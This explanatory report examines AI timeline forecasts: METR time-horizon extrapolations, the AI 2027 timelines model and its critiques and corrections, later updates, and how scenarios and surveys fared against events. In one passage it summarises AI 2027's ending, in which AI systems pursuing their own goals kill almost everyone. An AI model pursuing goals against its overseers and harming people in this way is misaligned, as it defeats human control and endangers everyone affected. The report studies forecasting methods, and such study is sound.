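Newer timeline models extrapolate from what AI systems can do, usually measured by METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A work year is roughly 2,000 hours, so reaching a horizon that long takes log₂(2,000 / 12), or about 7.4, doublings. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 89 days for AI models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The 7.4 doublings would take 1.8 years at the faster rate and 4.0 years at the slower one. The threshold is also debatable, so the table varies both the threshold and the doubling time.

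| Threshold | Doublings | 89 days per doubling | 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | April 2028 | November 2030 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | September 2028 | November 2031 |

Raising the threshold from a month to ten years, a factor of 120, delays the date by 20 months at the faster rate and 44 months at the slower one. For a threshold of one work year, the two rates give dates 26 months apart, although both come from the same set of measurements. METR's later figures are a horizon of about a work week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a work year after 5.6 more doublings, around May 2028 if counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026.

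Requiring more reliability also delays the forecast date. When AI 2027 was published, a model's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon. If that ratio holds, reaching an 80% success rate on year-long tasks takes two more doublings than reaching 50%, which adds six to 13 months.

The measurements have also changed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the statistical fit. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The doubling times in the table predate the correction. If the correction cut the horizon of the last model in a year of 89-day doublings by 20% and left the first model's unchanged, the doubling time would rise to 97 days, and the projected date for reaching a work-year horizon would be about eight weeks later.

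The shortage of long tasks is more serious. METR's suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate of the time horizon. An error that large equals 1.2 doublings, or three and a half to eight months of progress, depending on the doubling time. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the time horizons of the best models of 2025 fell. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company could train for them even without meaning to. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that by early 2026 models had nearly saturated even the expanded suite.

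The horizon is also easy to misread. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by a main author of the original study, explains that the horizon measures the human labor an AI system can replace, not how long the system can work alone. A system with a 2,000-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 2,000 hours. The author also thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

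### The timelines model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published its timelines model alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

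The forecasters disagreed widely about the threshold, which Eli Lifland set at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. They also allowed for several growth curves. In some runs every doubling took equally long (*exponential* growth), and in others each took 10% less time than the one before (*superexponential* growth). Lifland gave the superexponential curve a 45% chance. The model then added time for the system to become cheap and fast, and shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research.

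The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). His main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ approaches zero, so the total never exceeds T₀/α. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, an infinite number of doublings fits into 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon before 2030, and for dates after that the formula returns complex numbers.

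The starting horizon does not appear in T₀/α. A Reddit user tested this by changing the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The table shows why this change has little effect on the superexponential curve. The table leaves out the speed-up from AI research and counts a work year as 2,000 hours.

| Start | Threshold | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
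| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the predicted date by only eight months on the superexponential curve, but by more than 13 years on the exponential one. Switching from the exponential to the superexponential curve also reduces the effect of the forecasters' disagreement about the threshold from 28 months to eight.

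In the Reddit user's simulation, the superexponential curve determined only the early peak of the distribution, while the rest still depended on where progress started. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, but the median was 2035, presumably because many runs used the exponential curve.

### Six curves through the same points

METR's time-horizon data gave forecasters little basis for defending one unusual curve over another. The series had 11 points when titotal fitted two superexponential curves to it, each with three adjustable parameters. The fits were almost equally good, but by 2030 one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point.

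He then drew six curves, without endorsing any of them. Each was based on a plausible argument about which points to trust, and he recorded when each crossed the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
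| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

The top two curves have already failed. METR's latest figures are closer to one week than to six, and they are for a 50% success rate instead of 80%. The other four curves remain possible. The date changes by years down the table, and no setting of an exponential curve can produce the "never" in the last row.

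A sensitivity analysis can also miss such a result because its ranges are too narrow. The more complicated version of the AI 2027 model included the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. To estimate that date, the forecasters fitted a curve that levels off at an assumed ceiling of 2.0, and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. As titotal points out, all of these ceilings are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. The fit also didn't feed directly into the simulation, which used dates that each forecaster had entered by judgment.

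### The reply and the corrections

The forecasters replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many curves fit the data, but defended the superexponential one on theoretical grounds. They argued that an AI system better than people at every programming task would not fall behind at any task length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes. Because these skills carry over from one task to another, going from a time horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two.

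titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since taken literally it describes a task that would take a person forever. He also suspected that long tasks are harder for AI to learn because there are fewer examples and tutorials to train on. Part of this dispute is about definitions. The forecasters measure a task by how long people take, so an infinite horizon means only that AI can do whatever people can. For someone who measures a task by its number of steps, there is always a harder one. But agreeing on a definition would not establish how soon the doublings start to shorten, or by how much.

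In response to the 15-nanosecond test, the forecasters said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They argued that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a weaker starting point shifts the whole curve later. For example, if the starting horizon were one millisecond, about 20 doublings below 15 minutes, the first doubling on the AI 2027 settings would take 36 months instead of 4.5, and the curve would reach infinity after 30 years instead of fewer than four.

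This answers the charge of absurdity. It also means that the starting horizon and the doubling time are linked assumptions, so changing only one tests a model that the forecasters reject. The forecast then depends mostly on T₀ and α. Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the time until the horizon reaches infinity, but the original model used a single value for α. Lifland added a range in an update soon after publication.

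When titotal extended the model into the past, it gave a research speed multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that early AI tools had slowed research down. This exposed an error in the code. The forecasters thought that AI was making research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived. The code mistakenly set the halfway value to the geometric mean of these figures, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.1. The forecasters had meant to apply the mean only to the gain above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.9.

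Fixing this error delayed the median by nine months. Together with corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Trying different multipliers would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the model's forward projections looked reasonable. Sarma and colleagues recommend routine outside scrutiny of this kind for influential models, along with transparent sensitivity analyses and regular comparison of forecasts with events.

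The forecasters argued that an imperfect model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Others could at least run the code with their own assumptions. *The practical value of flawed models* did so, setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero. In a comment on titotal's post, Lifland estimated that making this change but keeping his own other assumptions would still give a chance above 10% of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

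### The AI Futures Model

The replacement model, published in December 2025, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can take over all of a company's programming. It still extrapolates METR's trend but adds limits on computing power and staff. It then tracks improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI can do all AI research and later surpasses the best people in nearly every field.

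With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year delay as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates for parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
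| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Much of the rest came from mistakes or omissions in the equations. For example, the old model implied that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, an assumption the forecasters had not noticed they were making. The new model includes the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

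The choice of curve still matters a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that replacing his superexponential curve with an exponential one moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder back five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the exponential curve gave 2030. Testing the curve at only one doubling time would therefore give a misleading idea of its importance.

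The published forecasts also include adjustments made outside the model. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had done the same with the earlier model, and later thought his adjusted date looked better than the model's.

### Why Kokotajlo's median moved

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons. The forecasters had switched to METR's newer task suite and added results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four months, and his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year.

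The update does not say how much each reason contributed to the change, but a simplified calculation gives some idea. It assumes that the 80% horizon starts at three hours, a quarter of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The table shows how many months the 80% horizon takes to reach the threshold if growth is exponential, and if each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the forecasters' median estimate. The calculation leaves out the other parts of the model and the effect of the new results on the starting point.

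| Threshold and doubling time | Exponential | Each doubling 8% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years, 5.5 months | 60 months | 41 months |
| 1 year, 5.5 months | 52 months | 37 months |
| 3 years, 4 months | 44 months | 30 months |
| 1 year, 4 months | 38 months | 27 months |

Lowering the threshold accounts for six to nine of the 23 months saved on the exponential curve, and three or four of the 14 saved on the other curve. Its share depends on which change is applied first, because removing a doubling saves more time when doublings are slow. On these assumptions, the lower threshold explains between a fifth and two-fifths of the time saved, and the faster doubling time explains the rest.

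Kokotajlo revised the doubling time partly because of METR's new results and partly because of further analysis of the old ones. He lowered the threshold because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change also responded to evidence, but it relied on his judgment because nobody has measured what time horizon an automated coder needs. The same model release therefore affected his forecast twice, through METR's trend and through his opinion of how far the trend has to go.

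### A threshold that is easier to define

In August 2026, the forecasters described "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about the curve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore adds two measures, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

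The simple version of the uplift model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. In the next table, one estimate changes at a time.

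| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 |

The disputed threshold now changes the answer by less than four months. Present uplift matters most, and the evidence about it conflicts. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. It comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate the benefit. Researchers can at least study present uplift, but they can't observe the skill needed for year-long tasks until AI systems are close to having it.

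Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be, because he chose the settings for all three methods and they share the model's assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views.

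The update also made clear that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts had left this condition vague. To estimate the probability that an automated coder will actually exist by 2030, a reader has to estimate the chance and length of any slowdown separately.

### When the equation matters more than the numbers

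The curve matters more the further the forecast extends beyond the data. The next table uses the AI 2027 settings, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Distance to the threshold | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 14 months | 12 months |
| 7.4 doublings | 33 months | 24 months |
| 16.3 doublings | 73 months | 37 months |

For a threshold three doublings away, like the week-long tasks in the report's opening example, the curves give nearly the same date. The forecaster can concentrate on the doubling time and the starting horizon, and she can soon check her forecast against new measurements. Sensitivity analysis works well here because it identifies quantities she can measure better. For a threshold sixteen doublings away, the choice of curve changes the date by three years, and a more precise starting horizon barely helps.

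New data may not settle the choice of curve in time. After one year, shortening doubling times produce a time horizon only 21% longer than constant ones, a difference far too small to detect when the top of a confidence interval is 2.3 times the estimate. After two years, the horizon is 3.7 times as long, which METR might detect if it had enough long tasks. By then, the superexponential forecaster is more than halfway to her 45-month limit. Kokotajlo worries that METR will have mostly stopped measuring horizons by 2027 because longer tasks are so expensive to build and to time people on.

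METR's trend has been steeper since 2024, which is consistent with a superexponential curve but does not settle whether the trend is superexponential. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards another explanation, that companies had begun to expand reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and could not keep expanding it at that pace. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones for which he had no reason to expect a superexponential trend.

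Until better evidence arrives, a forecaster can treat each curve as a scenario and publish its result separately. Kokotajlo's December settings would have given an automated coder in 2029 if doubling times get shorter and in 2034 if they don't. A reader who disagrees with him about which curve is more likely could then apply her own weights, which she can't do with a single median.

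## How published AI scenarios and probability forecasts have fared against events

Few AI forecasts can be checked against events yet. Sarma and colleagues count this among the field's main weaknesses, because calibration can't be measured without outcomes. The best evidence on scenarios comes from two storylines, one that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021 and one that he wrote with colleagues in 2025. The best evidence on probability forecasts comes from a large tournament in 2022 and several later surveys.

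### A scenario from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post describing each year from 2022 to 2026. He made his best guess about the first year, then assumed it was right and guessed what would follow. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says he mostly asked what the obvious next step would be once a technology existed. For example, developers with a model that predicts text would train it to hold conversations, then let it write notes to itself on the way to an answer, now called chain of thought. They would then have several models direct and check one another, as agent systems now do.

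| Subject | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | By 2023, enough to recoup training costs of over $100 million | OpenAI earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
| Progress in 2025 | Comes from running models for longer, not from making them bigger | Broadly the same |
| Chatbot users in 2026 | Hundreds of millions | Billions, by Kokotajlo's count |
| Chips | US and China clash over exports in 2024, and the shortage eases | US restricted exports in 2022, and the shortage got worse |
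| How agents learn | By playing games such as Diplomacy | From problems in maths, coding and web research |
| Politics | AI propaganda and censorship help split the internet along ideological lines | No such split |

Kokotajlo got the order of the technical steps right, and says he was partly lucky with the exact years. He did worse on factories and politics. He thinks a rough calculation could have prevented his mistake about games, since processing video is expensive and few customers would pay more for a chatbot that plays Minecraft. Testing assumptions is supposed to catch errors like this, but the scenario was a single storyline and he had not tested that step.

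The most enthusiastic assessment came from the blogger Scott Alexander, by then one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. He wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed several exceptions. An outside reader who checked the predictions for 2022 to 2024 line by line judged 19 of 35 fully correct, nine partly correct and seven wrong. Five of the seven wrong predictions were for 2024, the most distant year.

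Some of the predictions are too vague to grade. Kokotajlo told Collier that his claims about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were. He counts his prediction about propaganda as a miss but is unsure, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. In 2021, a forecasting platform would have required him to choose a measurable outcome, such as the share of posts on a named website that come from bots.

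### How the authors wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* used the same year-by-year method, with more people and far more numbers. In a podcast interview, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland says he and Kokotajlo began it in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Thomas Larsen joined later, Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

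In the story, AI automates coding in early 2027 and then speeds up its own development, reaching superintelligence within about a year. China steals a leading American model, which intensifies the race between the two countries. The story has two endings. In one, the American company keeps racing, and AI systems that have their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and makes its systems safe. The authors thought the first ending more likely. They included the second partly to avoid seeming more certain than they were.

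The date in the title of AI 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI when the project started, not from the timelines model that accompanied the story. The authors did the computing forecasts early and built the story around them. They did most of the work on the timelines model later, mainly to explain their reasoning, and by then moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant extensive rewriting. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031.

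The authors still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years. A distribution with a long tail can peak well before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. A storyline can show AGI arriving in only one year, so it can't convey the 45% chance that AGI arrives after 2029 or never.

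Choosing the most likely event at every step also produces an unrealistic story. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but there is a 52% chance that it happens at least once in two years. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will therefore leave out nearly all the surprises, but any particular surprise she adds will probably be wrong. Lifland thinks the story should have included more surprises, though he knows critics would have singled out each one.

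While writing the story, the authors spent some time looking for a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but they couldn't find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic to them. A forecaster who had only given the probability of a good outcome might not have noticed this obstacle. But the authors' failure to find such an ending is evidence about what they find plausible, and others may think of diplomacy that they did not.

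AI 2027 attracted more attention than Lifland had expected, at about the 90th percentile of his forecast. Many readers focused on the year in the title, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast. Journalists attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo even though the graphs named Lifland. When Lifland spoke to Filan, he believed that Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%, much lower than readers might assume from the title alone.

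### Measuring a scenario's pace

A storyline has no probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead measured how fast events were progressing relative to the scenario's timeline. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long. For example, the scenario's leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months after *AI 2027* was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication. A simple comparison of those times gives a pace between a third and a half.

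"Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions" found that, by its main measure, quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If that continued, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up the whole of 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

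The 65% depends on how the grades are combined. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was too many, so they averaged the grades within each subject and then across subjects. Without this grouping, the 15 grades have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With no allowance for slower growth, the rapid advance would start in December 2027 at a pace of 65% and in May 2027 at a pace of 84%.

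Individual grades also depend on judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the AI 2027 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error. The first figure is the better test of what the model implied, and the second of what the public was told.

Their prediction of how much AI speeds up software research got a low grade because they had since lowered their estimate of what the speed-up was at publication. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their old one for the start of the scenario, which counts as almost no progress on the pace measure. But the speed-up may have grown about as fast as they expected, from a lower starting point. In that case, they misjudged the speed-up at publication more than its later growth.

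Two graders judged the scenario's benchmark prediction very differently. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 72%. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the best actual score at 74.5%, a rise of less than a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gave the same model 80% and a newer one 82% in late September, and called the prediction "remarkably close" and a month late. The scores probably differ because companies publish a second, higher score for runs that use extra computing power.

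In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means that the new estimate and the earlier one cover different sets of predictions.

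Measuring the pace of events against the story also assumes that they are following the same course, only more slowly, but some of the story's developments had not happened at all. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026, and the update found no sign of this. The update listed public concern about AI as the story's largest numerical error, but noted that the survey chosen to measure it may have been a poor one. The story also had rivals three to nine months behind the leading company, whereas the leading American companies were within about two months of one another in early 2026. Changing the story's speed would not correct that error, because it concerns how many companies share the lead.

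Authors who grade their own predictions choose which ones count, how to read the vague ones and how to average the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't seem to have used that freedom to flatter themselves. They preferred 65% to the 75% and 84% they got by taking the predictions separately, and they published a spreadsheet so others could redo the work. Their verbal grades are harder to check. They marked many of the story's descriptions as correct, but admit that some were already true at publication. A reader also objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong.

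Independent graders' results also depend on what they count as a success and which predictions they include. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) followed 53 predictions and reported in April 2026 that 27 of them (51%) were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only 14 (26%) were confirmed. Leaving out the 22 predictions listed in the same table as "emerging" or "not yet testable" raises that 51% to 87%.

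### What forecasters expected over the same years

Forecasters who gave numbers in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Sarma and colleagues discuss forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in August 2021, the month of Kokotajlo's first scenario. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%.

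The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger and took place the following year. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), it had 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts, and 59 questions about long-run threats to humanity. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and later debated in mixed teams. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030.

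After months of debate, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. This disagreement led the Forecasting Research Institute to bring sceptics and concerned participants together in 2023.

The institute later scored the questions that had resolved and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened by mid-2025.

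| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On Brier's scale, where the worst possible score is 2, a forecast of 2.3% on the olympiad question scores 1.91 and a forecast of 8.6% scores 1.67. The experts did better on all four questions, but the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups across all subjects in the tournament. Accuracy on these short-range questions was also not correlated with estimates of extinction risk, so a good score by 2025 gives little reason to trust one side's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

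LEAP's panel also guessed too low on at least one early question. It forecast a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, but models reached 33%.

Forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected AI companies' combined revenue to be about half the actual amount. *AI 2027* overestimated the benchmark score by at least as much, but it was more accurate on revenue, projecting $18 billion a year for OpenAI against an actual $20 billion. This is one of the few cases where scenario and probability forecasts addressed similar questions over the same period.

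The forecast dates for AGI have not arrived, but changes in them are some evidence of how accurate the earlier forecasts were. Sarma and colleagues report that the dates implied by Metaculus questions went from about 50 years away to about five. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not revise in a predictable direction, so a long run of revisions toward earlier dates suggests that the first forecasts were too late. The shift is more striking because each year that passes without AGI should push the median date later if there is no other news.

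The revisions have not all gone in one direction, however. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 while he was writing *AI 2027*, and to about 2030 by the end of 2025. In 2026, he moved his forecast for automated coding earlier. Moving dates back and forth by two years is consistent with an honest response to noisy evidence, and it is a reason not to treat any single date as a finding.

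### How much the hits prove

This record is weak evidence that scenario writers did better than superforecasters, because the two groups were mostly answering different questions. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario foresaw the course of AI but gave no probability for an AI winning an olympiad gold medal. Superforecasters gave that outcome a 2% chance in a 2022 tournament, which did not ask when chatbots would start writing notes to themselves.

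People also remember Kokotajlo's scenario because it succeeded. Suppose a detailed five-year scenario has a 2% chance of matching events this well by luck. If 200 people each write one, the chance that at least one will match is 98%, compared with 18% if ten people do. Kokotajlo told Collier that fully fleshed-out stories are rare in forecasting, so ten may be closer to the true number of writers than 200. But a fair count would include people who made bold predictions about AI in other forms.

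Many published AI predictions have failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. A leading model had scored 37.2% by then. It also lists a forecast that a small model that kept learning as it worked would match GPT-4 within six months. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong and four could not yet be judged.

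*AI 2027* is better evidence on this point than the 2021 scenario, because readers singled it out before its outcomes were known. If Kokotajlo was lucky in 2021, that luck would not have helped him in 2025. Events have moved somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, but it has been recognisably right about coding, agents and revenue. The predictions graded so far looked less far ahead than those in the 2021 scenario, though, since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and they were for that year or the next.

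The number of predictions also exaggerates the amount of evidence. If n outcomes each have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With 15 predictions and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9. The true correlation is unknown, but a boom in AI investment would push up computing power, revenue and valuations together, so the 15 grades are probably worth far fewer than 15 separate tests.

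### Method or belief

Kokotajlo and the superforecasters differed in what they believed about AI as well as in how they made forecasts. He expected companies to keep training larger models and the models to keep getting better. He credits Ajeya Cotra's work, which projected the same trends with equations, when explaining his figures for model size. A forecaster with his beliefs could have estimated probabilities directly, without first writing a scenario, and also done well.

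Cotra's record supports this. In a retrospective that a reader quotes under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades, Alexander found that she had been close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. Her large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 243 and the second by less than four. Her estimate rested mainly on one study of progress on an easy image-recognition task. She had identified this as the input she was least sure of without needing a scenario, though correcting it required better data.

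Comparing people who used the same forecasting method but held different beliefs helps separate the effects of method and belief. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this comparison for a survey about 2025. Participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. Benchmark scores came in below most forecasts that year, so the participants who expected faster progress should have done worse on those questions. People with similar beliefs would have done better in 2022 using the same method.

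Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away. That person could have an excellent record on benchmark questions while disagreeing with Kokotajlo about almost every important claim in *AI 2027*.

Scenarios by people who expect slow progress would be a useful control. If detailed scenarios of this kind proved as accurate as Kokotajlo's, the method would explain much of his accuracy. His belief in fast progress would be the better explanation if they failed. Few such scenarios exist, and Lifland told Filan that he was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios *AI 2027* had prompted.

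*My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will get better at mediocre writing without producing good books, that the market for AI companions will at least double, and that characters run by language models will appear in a few big-budget games. It includes none of the dramatic events in *AI 2027*. The deadline for these predictions is the end of 2027, and several could also come true if AI progresses quickly.

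That overlap also makes *AI 2027* hard to grade. Until early 2027, its story is mostly about better coding tools and larger data centres, which many people with less dramatic views also expected. Suppose a reader gives the whole story's view of AI a 20% chance of being right. She thinks the events of 2025 and 2026 had a 50% probability if that view is right and a 40% probability if her alternative is right. By Bayes' rule, seeing those events raises her 20% only to 24%. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would know by the end of 2026 whether the explosive part of the story would begin in 2027.

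Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027 will be a sharper test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the probability at only about 6%. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better. A scenario supplies those steps, which may be its clearest advantage over a bare date. Readers of *AI 2027*, for example, could start checking it within months.

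### Forecasts that change what happens

AI forecasts can affect the events they predict, because companies, investors and governments may act on them. A warning can turn out to be false because people took precautions in response, and a prediction of a race can help start one if each side concludes that the other is already racing. Valuation forecasts are especially likely to influence outcomes, because a company's price depends directly on what investors expect. A persuasive story about fast growth can therefore help bring about the valuation it predicts.

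Suppose an AI accident has a 40% chance of happening if nobody expects one, and that precautions reduce the chance as the published forecast f rises, so that

P(accident) = 0.4 − 0.2f

In a simple example, an accident has a 40% chance of happening if no forecast is published, and publishing a forecast of f lowers that chance by 0.2f. A forecaster who ignores her own influence publishes 40%, and the chance falls to 32%. To be right after people react, she has to publish the number that satisfies f = 0.4 − 0.2f, which is about 33%. In practice, she won't know how strongly people will react. If the accident doesn't happen, her critics may count a useful warning as a failed forecast.

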